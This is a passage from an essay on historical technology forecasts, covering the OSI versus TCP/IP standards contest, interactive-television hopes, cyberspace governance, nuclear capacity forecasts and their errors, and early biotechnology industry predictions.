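TCP/IP kept spreading, and NIST appointed a panel of federal staff to look at the policy again. A NIST list of its members includes Medin and Michael Corrigan, who appears to be the man who chaired the first meeting of the internet's main standards group in 1986. In its final report of May 1994, the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). On 15 May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced that agencies no longer had to specify GOSIP, ending a requirement that had lasted less than five years.

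### Why the committees lost to working code

The most useful explanation comes from Jerry Mulvenna, who was on the losing side. He had run the Bureau's OSI test network and was NIST's contact for GOSIP. Mulvenna and Boland (1996) wrote in *Data Communications Strategy* that an OSI standard could take five years or more from proposal to approval. Delegates reached consensus by allowing everybody's options, and public workshops then had to spend more time deciding which ones to use. Nobody built products while the committees were writing, so mistakes stayed in the text. Only a few centres could sell the documents, and only on paper.

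The internet's engineers had a faster procedure. Their standards group, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), put its drafts online, and members built trial versions as they went along, so they found faults early. David Clark, one of its leaders, summed up this approach in 1992 by rejecting "kings, presidents, and voting" in favour of rough consensus and running code. Russell (2006) traces the history of the phrase in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*.

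Free software also helped TCP/IP a lot. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told IEEE Spectrum that a computing director could have TCP/IP immediately for free, or pay for something more complete and elaborate. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, then an OSI advocate, received a standing ovation in Europe for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

Bureaucracy was only part of OSI's problem. Anyone with an interest could join its committees, including IBM, whose delegates, by one participant's account, skilfully played the others off against each other. The computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standards included both. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's argument that the internet's designers had to satisfy one customer, the Defense Department. The department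 had also paid for most of the running code, which made it easier to agree on. Mulvenna and Boland also thought the IETF moved faster because its members were mostly North American and shared more interests.

### Did a network of people beat the state?

The popular account, in which volunteer engineers with no official standing defeated the world's governments, is partly true. The IETF held no membership votes and had no power to compel anyone. The ARPANET's planners had not provided for email, mailing lists or news, and people who wanted these services built them. After 1986 Dan Lynch, a consultant who had helped manage the ARPANET's move to TCP, organised conferences that taught manufacturers how to use the protocols. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*, a marketing manager at one of those manufacturers contrasted OSI's well-funded organisations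 with "Dan Lynch and his answering machine".

But the state paid for most of the engineers' salaries and machines. ARPA funded the research, and the Defense Department contracted universities and the engineering firm BBN to write TCP/IP for IBM's systems and for Unix, the operating system that many universities used. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded regional computer networks in 1985 and a national backbone to link them in 1987, all on TCP/IP. The state was therefore the leading actor as funder, and a network of people, mostly paid with public money, did much of the building. Firms joined as TCP/IP spread, and by 1987 more than 140 were selling or developing products for it.

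On this evidence, the contest was partly between two arms of the American government, with ARPA and NSF backing TCP/IP and the Commerce Department backing OSI. The Defense Department was on both sides. Its research agency, ARPA, had created TCP/IP, but its senior officials endorsed OSI from 1985 and helped write GOSIP. Public funding gave TCP/IP a lead that later government support for OSI did not overcome. Governments elsewhere mostly backed OSI or their own designs, such as France's Minitel and the Soviet plan for a national computer network.

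Anthony Rutkowski, who worked for the telephone company Sprint and then for the Internet Society, gives the state an even larger role, but later. In CircleID's *How the Clinton “Village” Transformed Internet Paradigms*, he argues that OSI was still "poised to inherit the world" in 1992 and that Bill Clinton's election stopped it. Clinton's staff had used email in the campaign and demanded an internet connection for the White House, which Sprint at first supplied over a very slow link. Clinton told his cabinet to set up websites and urged foreign leaders to do the same, and officials briefed governments abroad.

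In the comments on the article, Dave Crocker, an early internet engineer, replied that OSI had already lost by 1993. In the 1980s his company asked customers what help they would need in moving from TCP/IP to OSI, and they asked for help moving the other way. One of those customers was the computing department of ISO itself. Rutkowski then conceded that most of OSI was failing in the market as Clinton took office, but maintained that the administration had affected how fast and how far the internet spread. Both men took part in these events and have reputations at stake, but the dates support Crocker. The standing ovation came in 1989, and the purchasing rule was already full of exceptions in 1990. Rutkowski's weaker claim seems reasonable, and it would again make the state partly responsible for the internet's spread.

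The 1985 committee knew who was behind each set of protocols, so naming a different actor would probably not have prevented its mistake. I think its main errors were about timing and cost, because it expected commercial OSI products within "many months" and assumed they would be cheap. Almost as important, it misjudged what firms would do, treating manufacturers' endorsements as commitments to build. If good OSI products had gone on sale in 1986, its forecast might well have come true with the same actors.

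### The information superhighway

The internet was still a research system when American companies began planning to bring digital services into the home. In April 1993, Time's cover story *Take A Trip into the Future on the Electronic Superhighway* described an "information highway" that would bring films on demand, shopping and video calls to the television set. Cable and telephone companies were competing to build it, and Time predicted they could extend their pilot projects to most of the country within six or seven years. John Sculley, the chairman of Apple, thought the combined industry could take in $3.5 trillion worldwide by 2001. US gross national product was about $5.9 trillion at the time of the forecast.

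The Time article acknowledged unusually openly that the highway's shape would depend partly on who built it. Cable companies thought of mass entertainment, telephone companies thought of two-way calls they could charge for, and computer users wanted a bigger version of the bulletin boards they already used. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, imagined a nation of amateur video broadcasters.

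Time placed the internet in this race as the government's entry and called the government "the dark horse". Seventeen years later, Elmer-DeWitt (2010), who wrote the article, recalled in *The Info Highway* that he had described the internet itself as the dark horse behind the telephone and cable companies. His later account leaves out the government, much as the popular story about OSI does.

The technology was less ready than the companies' announcements suggested. Near Denver, the cable company TCI offered what looked like films on demand from a list of 2,000. Time reported that when a customer chose one, a bell rang in a building a few miles away, and an attendant had five minutes to find the tape and put it in a video recorder. TCI's planned merger with the telephone company Bell Atlantic fell through within months. Gomery's *In Search of The Cybermarket* puts the deal at $15 billion,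 while the Los Angeles Times' *The Internet* puts it at more than $30 billion.

Time's parent company, Time Warner, ran the most ambitious trial, the Full Service Network in suburban Orlando, Florida. It was due to open early in 1994 with 4,000 subscribers. It started in December 1994 with six homes (Kotelly, 1995, *Time Warner delivers full-service video network*) and reached about 4,000 over the next two and a half years (Next TV, *Orlando Revisited*). Customers could order films, play games against their neighbours, shop from catalogues and check their bank accounts.

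Time Warner gave few details of the cost. The analyst Mark Stahlman, a sceptic, put it at $15,000 per subscriber in The Moscow Times' *Infobahn Still a Distant Prospect*, or $60 million for 4,000 homes. The company's engineer declined to give a figure and objected that a prototype always costs far more than the final product. He was right, but the final product was expensive too. Florida Trend's *Business Beat* cites an estimate by the market-research firm Forrester Research of about $1,200 per household for a typical cable company. A household spending $20 a month would take five years to cover that, not counting what the company paid for films.

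Time Warner closed the trial in 1997. *Time* magazine called it perhaps the most expensive pizza-delivery system ever invented. *FSN*, a sympathetic history from the cable industry's Syndeo Institute, says the prototype clearly could not grow beyond Orlando, but credits it with encouraging cable operators to upgrade their lines for video on demand.

Time's forecast of films on demand in most homes by 2000 would have failed even if it had named the internet's engineers as the builders. Most people then reached the internet over ordinary telephone lines, which were much too slow for films, and somebody still had to pay for faster ones. The error about interactive television was therefore largely one of cost, which also made the date wrong. *Two Cultures, the Internet and Interactive TV* describes an older and more accurate expectation that telephone companies would gradually extend fibre-optic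 lines toward homes by 2015 or 2020.

The forecasters picked the right kind of actor to lay the lines but wrongly assumed that the same companies would choose the services carried over them. Cable companies did build much of the fast connection to American homes, but by September 1996 *Wired for Speed* (Krantz, 1996) reported that they were selling internet access over it. Ten years after the Orlando trial, Time Warner Cable had 3.7 million customers for high-speed data and 1.4 million for subscription video on demand, according to company figures in Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later*. By the end of 1993, *Time*'s own *First Nation in Cyberspace* had pointed out that the internet already provided free much of what Time Warner and Bell Atlantic were planning to sell.

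### A cyberspace without states

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who had founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Kapor, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* to protest a new American law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments, adding that they had no means of enforcement that users had reason to fear. The claim about sovereignty is moral, so later events cannot refute it, but the claim about enforcement is a forecast. It assumes that a network of people could govern itself and that no state could block it.

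In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that Barlow had objected to, so one branch of the state restrained another. Another part of the law shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, which later helped large platforms grow.

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two American law professors, answered the enforcement claim in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) by arguing that a government seldom needs to catch individual users. It can instead put pressure on the companies that connect them, such as internet providers, search engines and banks, which have staff and property within its borders. Their main example began in 2000, when a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that it could locate about 70 per cent of them.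 Yahoo, which had assets in France, soon removed the items from its auctions.

They also describe a case from January 1998, when Jon Postel, who had long managed the internet's addresses under government contracts, asked the operators of most of the central machines that translate names into addresses to take their instructions from his computer. The operators complied. An adviser to President Clinton objected, and Postel reversed the change within about a week, so even the network of people who ran the system yielded to the government that had funded it.

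Yochai Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks*, also published in 2006, made a more careful case for a network of people. Benkler, another law professor, argued that cheap computers and connections had given hundreds of millions of people the equipment to produce information, so they could make useful things together without firms to organise them or prices to motivate them. His examples included free software and Wikipedia, the encyclopedia written by volunteers. He did not think the outcome was certain, and expected established industries to fight it through law and policy.

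That year Benkler made a bet with the writer Nicholas Carr about whether volunteers or paid workers would produce the most influential websites within five years. In 2012 Carr declared victory, pointing to the commercial companies behind the most popular blogs and videos. Benkler replied that he had won, since people posted on the big social sites without pay. They disagreed because a site such as YouTube, which Google had owned since 2006, has unpaid contributors and a commercial owner. YouTube comes close to the nation of video broadcasters that Kapor imagined in 1993, except that one firm runs it and sells the advertising.

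Volunteers still matter. Wikipedia remains among the most visited sites in the world, and Google's Android phones run on Linux, an operating system core that began as a hobby project, though firms now employ many of the people who work on it. Benkler was mostly right about who the producers would be, but he underestimated how far a few firms would control distribution. He needed to assign production and distribution to different actors. Replacing volunteers with firms throughout his argument would not fix it, because his account of production depends on volunteers.

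The concentration that disappointed Benkler's readers also made it easier to apply Goldsmith and Wu's mechanism, because a government can reach one large company more easily than a million volunteers. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google, which handled about nine in ten American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

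## Forecasts of nuclear power capacity

A power reactor costs far more than hobbyists or volunteers can pay, so states and large firms have built all of them. Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s could therefore predict fairly easily who would build reactors. They had more trouble predicting who would block them, because licensing and building a plant could take up to a decade, which gave many people a chance to stop it.

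The best-known prediction about nuclear power dates from September 1954, when Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that they could expect their children to have electricity "too cheap to meter". Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian reactors. Campaigners still use the phrase against the industry, as in WISE's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*. But the prediction is harder to score than a forecast of capacity. Strauss gave no number and no date more exact than a generation, and historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors, which split atoms, or the fusion reactors that the AEC was then studying in secret. The industry was less optimistic than Strauss, and in the early 1960s most people in business and government did not expect nuclear power to compete with coal and oil on cost until the 1970s.

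### Forecasts for 1980 and 2000

Forecasters measure capacity in gigawatts (GW), and a large reactor supplies about one. In 1975 the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, published a review of such forecasts. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, collected twelve years of predictions of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980:

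| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The country had 49.7 GW on 1 January 1979, according to Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development*, and little more than 50 GW at the end of 1980. The oldest forecast was therefore the closest, though it was too low. Later forecasts got worse for nine years, although forecasts usually improve as their date approaches. The 1971 forecast was three times the actual capacity, and the 1974 forecast of 102 GW, made only six years ahead, was still double. The 1974 figure was close to the 97 GW that the IAEA's *Climate Change and Nuclear Power* lists for the country in April 2000.

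Goodman and Krymm forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2000 in their reference case and 5,300 GW in a "hypothetical maximum" case. At the end of that year the world had 438 reactors with a capacity of 351 GW, according to the IAEA. The reference case was about ten times the actual capacity and the maximum about fifteen times. They also thought there was a good case for expecting reactors to supply more than half of the world's electricity by then, but the actual share was about 16 per cent. At the 70 per cent of full output they assumed, 3,600 GW of reactors would have generated more electricity than the world used in 2000.

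Critics of nuclear power usually quote a different number, the 4,450 GW that the IAEA forecast in 1974 for 2000. A 1992 report by the Worldwatch Institute, WISE-Paris and Greenpeace contrasted this forecast with the capacity then likely for 2000. Nuclear Engineering International (2004) reprints the passage, and Mycle Schneider Consulting's *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report* repeated it in 2007.

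Goodman and Krymm's figures of 3,600 and 5,300 GW come from a table they credit to the IAEA and date to September 1974. The midpoint is exactly 4,450, the critics' number. The critics do not explain that number, and the table is a revised version of a 1974 conference paper, which might itself have contained 4,450. Still, the midpoint seems the most likely origin. If so, the critics averaged the agency's best estimate with a ceiling it had calculated to test the supply of uranium and enrichment, and overstated the forecast by almost a quarter.

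### The planner who picks the cheapest plant

The price of oil quadrupled in less than three months in the winter of 1973–74. Goodman and Krymm estimated that generating a kilowatt-hour would take 1.6 cents' worth of oil but at most 0.4 cents' worth of nuclear fuel, even if uranium ore tripled in price. A nuclear plant running at 65 per cent of full output would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, repaying the extra cost of building a reactor within three to four years. On these figures, every large power station meant to run around the clock should be nuclear from 1980 on, until reactors made up about 60 per cent of capacity.

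This calculation assumes a planner who compares the costs of power stations and builds the cheapest. The IAEA assumed the same planner in its surveys of developing countries. For each country, it worked out a near-optimum programme for expanding the power system and took the number, size and timing of reactors from that programme. Goodman and Krymm had less information about the Soviet Union, so they assumed that the past relationship between its nuclear programme and the American one would continue. A mistake about American utilities could therefore carry over into the Soviet forecast.

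The forecasters knew that real decisions depended on more than cost. The constraints they listed included licensing, public attitudes, government commitment, and the difficulty of borrowing heavily when interest rates were at their peak, and they noted that several of these could not be quantified. In the maximum case they removed every constraint specific to nuclear power within ten years, leaving cost as the only criterion, and reactors reached 60 per cent of the world's capacity. In the reference case the share was close to 40 per cent.

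The gap between the two cases roughly shows how much weight Goodman and Krymm gave to regulators, objectors and hesitant governments, though the reference case also drew on national plans. Together these constraints cut the forecast nuclear share by a third. Reactors actually made up about a tenth of capacity in 2000. Goodman and Krymm considered the actors who might block reactors, but they greatly underestimated either those actors or something else that held reactors back.

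The required pace of construction was reason to doubt the forecast at the time. Growing from 92 GW in 1975 to 3,600 GW in 2000 would have meant finishing about 140 GW of reactors every year, but utilities around the world ordered 53 GW in 1974, the best year on record.

### Dividing the tenfold error

A forecaster can overestimate nuclear capacity by expecting too many power stations of every kind or by expecting too many of them to be nuclear. The reference case allows a separate estimate of each mistake. If 3,600 GW was close to 40 per cent of the total, the expected total was about 9,000 GW. The real total for 2000 was about 3,500 GW. This fits the figures in Semenov, Guthrie and Tatsuta (1991), who put world capacity at 2,795 GW in 1990 and expected 3,809 GW by 2000. The two mistakes multiply:

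9,000 / 3,500 × 40% / 10% = 2.6 × 4 ≈ 10

The factor of 2.6 comes from overestimating demand. World capacity was 1,830 GW in 1978, so reaching 9,000 GW by 2000 required growth of about 7.5 per cent a year. Capacity actually grew by about 3 per cent a year. Goodman and Krymm wrote that before the oil crisis, people firmly believed electricity consumption would grow by 7 to 8 per cent a year. They also warned that the crisis had made demand much harder to forecast, but they seem to have kept the old rate in their total.

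The factor of 4 covers everything that reduced the nuclear share, so it exaggerates the role of the blocking actors. Two other causes were cost, discussed below, and slow growth in demand. Utilities build most new power stations to meet new demand, so if demand barely rises, reactors cannot gain a large share even when every planner prefers them.

A second calculation allows for this. The forecast implied that reactors would make up about half of the capacity added worldwide between 1978 and 2000. If they had made up half of the capacity actually added, about 1,670 GW, nuclear capacity in 2000 would have been about 920 GW. By this method, the demand error accounts for a factor of 3.9 and everything else for a factor of 2.6. The 3.9 is probably somewhat high, because the calculation leaves out replacements for old power stations, which could also have been reactors. The demand error therefore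 accounts for a factor of between 2.6 and 3.9, and the other causes together for a factor of between 2.6 and 4.

A forecaster in 1975 who had identified every blocking actor and correctly predicted a nuclear share of a tenth, but used the demand expected at the time, would still have forecast 900 GW, more than two and a half times the actual figure.

The IAEA's economists soon lowered their figures. Goodman and Krymm's reference case included 2,960 GW outside the centrally planned economies. A year later, in *Estimates of Future Demand for Uranium and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Services*, Krymm and Woite lowered this to 1,500 to 1,800 GW and warned that the new estimate might also change. In 1977 the IAEA halved its 1974 estimate for developing countries, mainly because of the 1974–75 recession and weaker demand for energy.

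By 1980 Krymm and Charpentier expected 1,030 to 1,650 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2000, three to nearly five times the actual figure. Their forecast of nuclear generation was closer, at 5,720 to 9,140 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) against an actual 2,448, because reactors ran at about 80 per cent of full output instead of the assumed 65 per cent. They overestimated total electricity use by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 and the nuclear share of it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

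Krymm and Charpentier blamed "human and political factors" for the fall in utilities' reactor orders from 52 in 1974 to nine in 1978, arguing that neither economics nor technical trouble could account for it. They cited a finished and paid-for plant that could not open, evidently Zwentendorf in Austria, which voters narrowly rejected in November 1978. Although building costs had risen sharply, they judged that large reactors were still more economical than plants burning imported oil and, in most industrial countries, than coal plants. But a utility has little reason to order any plant if its customers need no more electricity.

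### Actors missing from the American forecasts

In the United States, dozens of utilities, most of them private companies, decided separately whether to order a reactor, with no planner like the one in the IAEA's calculations. Other actors influenced the price the utilities faced and what happened after they ordered.

Reactor makers' pricing pushed the early forecasts too high. In December 1963 General Electric (GE) sold the complete Oyster Creek plant to a New Jersey utility at a fixed price. According to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), GE and Westinghouse sold 14 plants on such terms and lost significant sums on them. The prices made nuclear power look competitive with coal in much of the country, and orders soared in 1966 and 1967. Between 1964 and 1967, the forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980 nearly doubled, from 75 to 145 GW. But the prices reflected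 a sales strategy rather than the cost of building a reactor, and many utilities had already ordered plants by the time they had to pay the real cost themselves.

A court ruling caused one of the first serious delays. The AEC had told its licensing boards that they need not consider a plant's environmental effects, other than radiation, unless somebody raised them. A Baltimore utility was building the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, and nearby residents sued the AEC. On 23 July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a federal appeals court ruled that a new environmental law required the AEC to weigh these effects itself. Licensing slowed drastically while the AEC rewrote its rules. The forecast for 1980 fell from 151 GW in 1971 to 132 GW in 1972, which is consistent with the delay, though other things were changing too. Calvert Cliffs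 was still completed, and its two reactors opened in 1975 and 1977.

Local objectors could rarely stop a plant by protest alone. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the building site in spring 1977. Hearings and lawsuits probably did more than the occupation to delay the plant. Its owners cancelled one of the two reactors, the main owner went bankrupt in 1988, and the other reactor entered service only in 1990.

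State utility commissions set the prices utilities may charge, so they decide whether a utility recovers the cost of a plant. While inflation was low, they had mostly let utilities pass their costs on to customers. In 1985 New York's commission ruled that the Long Island Lighting Company had spent about $1.4 billion imprudently on its Shoreham reactor and could not charge customers for it. The ruling also showed other utilities that their shareholders might have to pay for overruns. Shoreham never entered commercial service, mainly because the state and county refused to take part in evacuation plans.

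Lenders and shareholders had to finance a plant years before it earned anything. In April 1974 Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, skipped its dividend for the first time since the nineteenth century, and investors sold shares in utilities across the country. Later that year and in 1975, utilities postponed or cancelled many reactors. In January 1982 a group of public utilities in Washington state abandoned two partly built reactors it could no longer finance, and in July 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

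Different actors affected different forecasts. A reactor had to be ordered by about 1972 to run by 1980, so Seabrook, Shoreham and the Washington default explain hardly any of the error in the 1980 figures. The reactor makers' prices, the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the utilities' money troubles of 1974 came early enough to affect them. The later events bear on the AEC's forecast for 2000, which Goodman and Krymm quote as 850 to 1,400 GW for the United States alone. According to WISE, American utilities had by then ordered more than 200 reactors, half of which they never completed. Even if they had finished every one, the country would have had perhaps a quarter of the AEC's lower figure.

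### Construction costs and interest rates

The forecasters also greatly underestimated costs. Komanoff, in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of new reactors rose sixfold over about fifteen years. He attributed most of the rise to the plants' greater complexity and scope and to closer supervision by regulators. He blamed the industry and the federal government for failing to foresee it.

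If regulators caused the rise, it would count as the work of a blocking actor, and there is good evidence that they caused part of it. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the number of official guides on how to design and build reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and some of the new rules applied to plants that were already half built. Pielke also cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which found that reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, when part of a Pennsylvania reactor's core melted, had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, before interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident, since troubled projects that were already behind schedule were more likely to be unfinished when it happened.

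Other evidence suggests that the utilities and their contractors also had difficulties. Products normally get cheaper to make with repetition, but Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that later American plants of a given design cost more than the first. More than half of the increase came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers on site, rather than from the reactor hardware. Both new safety rules and bad management can lead to extra supervision, so this finding does not settle how much of the cost to assign to regulators.

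Interest rates made each delay more expensive. A utility borrows while it builds and pays interest for years before it sells any electricity. If it spends evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, the final bill is roughly

final cost = construction cost × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

If a plant takes six years to build and the interest rate is 7 per cent, interest adds about a quarter to its cost. If either the rate or the building time doubles, interest adds 57 per cent. If both double, it adds 160 per cent, and the plant costs about twice as much as it would have at the original rate and building time. Yields on utility bonds roughly doubled between the early 1970s and 1981. Part of that rise only reflected inflation, so the real burden grew less than this calculation implies. But an eighteen-month delay that would have been a nuisance in 1965 could ruin a project in 1981. Inflation and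 the central bank had raised interest rates, which gave courts and objectors more power because delays had become more expensive.

Utilities also cancelled coal plants in these years, although nuclear regulators and anti-nuclear protesters had not delayed those. Weak demand is the simplest explanation for both kinds of cancellation. France offers a partial comparison. In 1973 its planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, and it used 430. But the single state company that made the decisions abandoned none of the reactors it had ordered, as Global Chance, a French group critical of the programme, points out.

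Who made the decisions therefore affected how a country responded to the same disappointment. For the world as a whole, the demand error was still the largest cause. If blocking actors caused half of the remaining error, in multiplicative terms, they account for a factor of 1.6 to 2 in an error of ten. Construction costs probably account for at least as much, and *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis, 2011) still described them as a key obstacle to new plants in the United States a generation later.

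### The latest projections

Forecasts made since 2000 have missed by much less, in both directions. The US Energy Information Administration's 2000 forecast implied about 303 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2020, and by 2005 it had raised the figure to 411 GW (Nuclear Engineering International, 2005). The IAEA's most conservative forecast in 2005 was about 430 GW (Scoop, *UN Forecasts Growth In Nuclear Energy Industry*). Actual capacity in 2020 was 393 GW, including Japanese reactors that had stood idle since the Fukushima accident of 2011 (Asia Business Daily, *IAEA Raises 2050 Nuclear Power Generation Forecast*). The forecasts were this accurate in large part because owners kept existing reactors open. Assuming no change from the 367 GW of 2005 would have given a closer forecast than the IAEA's.

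The IAEA has now raised its projections six years in a row. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, reported that in September 2026 the agency counted 377 GW at the end of 2025 and projected 641 to 1,045 GW for 2050 and 696 to 1,284 GW for 2060. Five years earlier, its high case for 2050 had been 792 GW. The low case assumes that current trends continue with few changes in law and policy. The high case assumes that governments also carry out their stated intentions to expand nuclear power. The difference between the two cases therefore depends on whether governments keep their promises, whereas Goodman and Krymm assumed a planner who compared costs.

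The high case needs about 1,017 GW of new reactors by 2060, or 30 GW a year. The world last connected that much annually in the mid-1980s, when utilities were finishing reactors ordered in the previous decade. More than a quarter of the new capacity would come from small modular reactors (up to 300 MW each), and only the first few are running or under construction. Owners would also have to keep 70 per cent of today's capacity running until 2060.

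The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN in October 2026 that electrification, AI data centres and technology companies' demand for carbon-free power would drive the growth (Lederer (2026), in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*). Technology companies are a new kind of customer for nuclear power, but so far they have mostly signed contracts for electricity rather than ordered large reactors. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for twenty years, which gave the reactor's owner a reason to reopen it.

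States and state-owned companies still place most of the orders. In the late 1990s the only countries still building reactors were ones such as China and Japan, whose governments protected their power companies from competition, according to edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive*. More than 60 reactors are now under construction, more of them in China than anywhere else, and Russia's state company Rosatom builds most exported reactors. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in nuclear generation in 2025 to Asia, while output fell in Western and Central Europe. The IAEA cites renewed interest from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank as one reason for raising its projections. Total electricity generation is growing faster than nuclear generation, however, and the nuclear share of electricity fell from 8.7 per cent in 2024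 to 8.4 per cent in 2025.

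## Forecasts of the biotechnology industry

Genetic engineering was much cheaper to enter than nuclear power. In 1973 the American scientists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced chosen genes into bacteria, which copy the genes as they multiply and can make the proteins the genes code for. By 1982 diabetics could inject human insulin made by bacteria. The work needed trained people and fairly modest equipment, so a conglomerate, a university or a company with a dozen employees could do it.

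Forecasters disagreed about who would lead the biotechnology industry. In the 1980s American officials worried about Japan's large companies and the ministries that encouraged them. Twenty years later a few scientists expected amateurs to change biology as they had changed computing. Forecasters of genetically modified crops thought mostly about seed companies and farmers, and little about supermarkets.

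### The 1984 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science. In its 1984 report *Commercial Biotechnology*, it judged that the United States led the field and that Japan was likely to be its main competitor, followed by West Germany, Britain, Switzerland and France.

Only a few products had reached the market by the end of 1983, so OTA could not compare countries by sales or prices. It compared them on ten factors instead, which OTA's *Framework for Analysis*, the chapter on method, ranks by importance:

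| Importance | Factors |
|---|---|
| Most | Finance and tax incentives for firms; government research funding; trained staff |
| Moderate | Safety and environmental regulation; patents and trade secrets; links between universities and industry |
| Least | Antitrust law; international trade and technology transfer; government targeting of the industry; public perception |

The United States did well on the most important factors, except that it trained few production engineers. OTA picked Japan because it expected competition to shift from discovering products to making them. Bacteria that produce a protein in a flask must also produce it in a large tank, and engineers must then purify it. Japanese companies had fermented amino acids and antibiotics for decades, and Japan had more fermentation plants and engineers than the United States. In 1983 the American government spent $511 million on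 basic research in biotechnology and only $6.4 million on production problems that the whole industry shared.

The Japanese state had a smaller part in OTA's reasoning. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had named biotechnology a key technology in 1981. OTA's *Country Summaries* puts all Japanese government funding for biotechnology in 1983 at $67 million, about an eighth of what the US government spent on basic research alone. MITI's own projects shared a little over $100 million among 14 companies over ten years. OTA warned readers not to overstate this money. It thought MITI mattered more for persuading companies to commit to biotechnology. More than 150 established companies had reorganised their research since 1980.

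Gary Saxonhouse, an economist who worked on the assessment as a contractor, doubted that Japan had much of a plan. *Biotechnology in Japan*, a chapter in a National Academy Press book of the mid-1980s, reports his view that most of the aid went to declining industries such as chemicals, textiles and paper. He also thought Japan's interest was a reaction to events in America, where the Supreme Court had allowed patents on microorganisms in 1980. Japanese officials feared that Washington was using patents to keep their companies out, so each government seems to have believed the other had a strategy.

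The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described the American biotechnology industry accurately. Venture capital had funded more than 100 American start-ups since 1976, while in Japan and Europe almost all biotechnology companies were established firms. OTA expected the start-ups to supply the inventions and established companies to supply money, factories and sales staff.

### The record of firms and drugs

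Seven years later, OTA reassessed the industry in *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991). It called government targeting one of the least significant factors in competitiveness and found that MITI's efforts had been less successful than many had anticipated. Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* quotes the project director, Kevin O'Connor, as saying that "money without innovative science doesn't cut it."

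The United States had 403 specialised biotechnology companies by 1988, and US sales of biotechnology drugs reached about $2 billion in 1990. Most of the companies were still losing money. Of the fifteen approved drugs and vaccines that OTA listed, start-ups such as Genentech and Amgen sold seven, and established companies or their subsidiaries sold eight. Some of the eight had begun in start-ups, including Eli Lilly's insulin, which Genentech had developed. This was roughly the division of labour that OTA had described in 1984. No Japanese company appeared on the list.

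Forecasters had expected Japan to exploit biotechnology best because of its wealth and its skill in production. By June 1990 Japanese companies held 36 per cent of the world's biotechnology patents, compared with 41 per cent for American companies and 19 per cent for European ones. But Callan (1996), in *Why Production Technology is not a Measure of Competitiveness in the Biotechnologies*, counted only one truly Japanese discovery among some two dozen biotechnology drugs. Callan argues that production skill had not yet mattered much. A company that is first to find and patent a useful protein has no direct competitor to undercut it, so it can afford an inefficient factory.

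Finding proteins depended on academic biology, and Japanese companies had little access to it. The United States awarded 35 times as many biology doctorates a year as Japan. Japanese professors were civil servants, and strict rules limited their work for companies. A scientist who left for a start-up would have struggled to find another post if it failed. Venture capitalists had no quick way to sell their shares, because a company needed five years of profits before it could list on the Tokyo stock exchange. Callan reports 850 specialised biotechnology firms in the United States and one in Japan.

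### Wrong kind of actor or wrong country?

The contrast between start-ups and old companies looks like evidence that observers had assumed the wrong kind of actor. Darby and Zucker (1999), in *Local Academic Science Driving Organizational Change*, found that new companies made up 77.3 per cent of the American firms using biotechnology and 6.3 per cent of the Japanese ones. They think even the Japanese figure is too high, because most of the apparent newcomers were probably offshoots of older companies.

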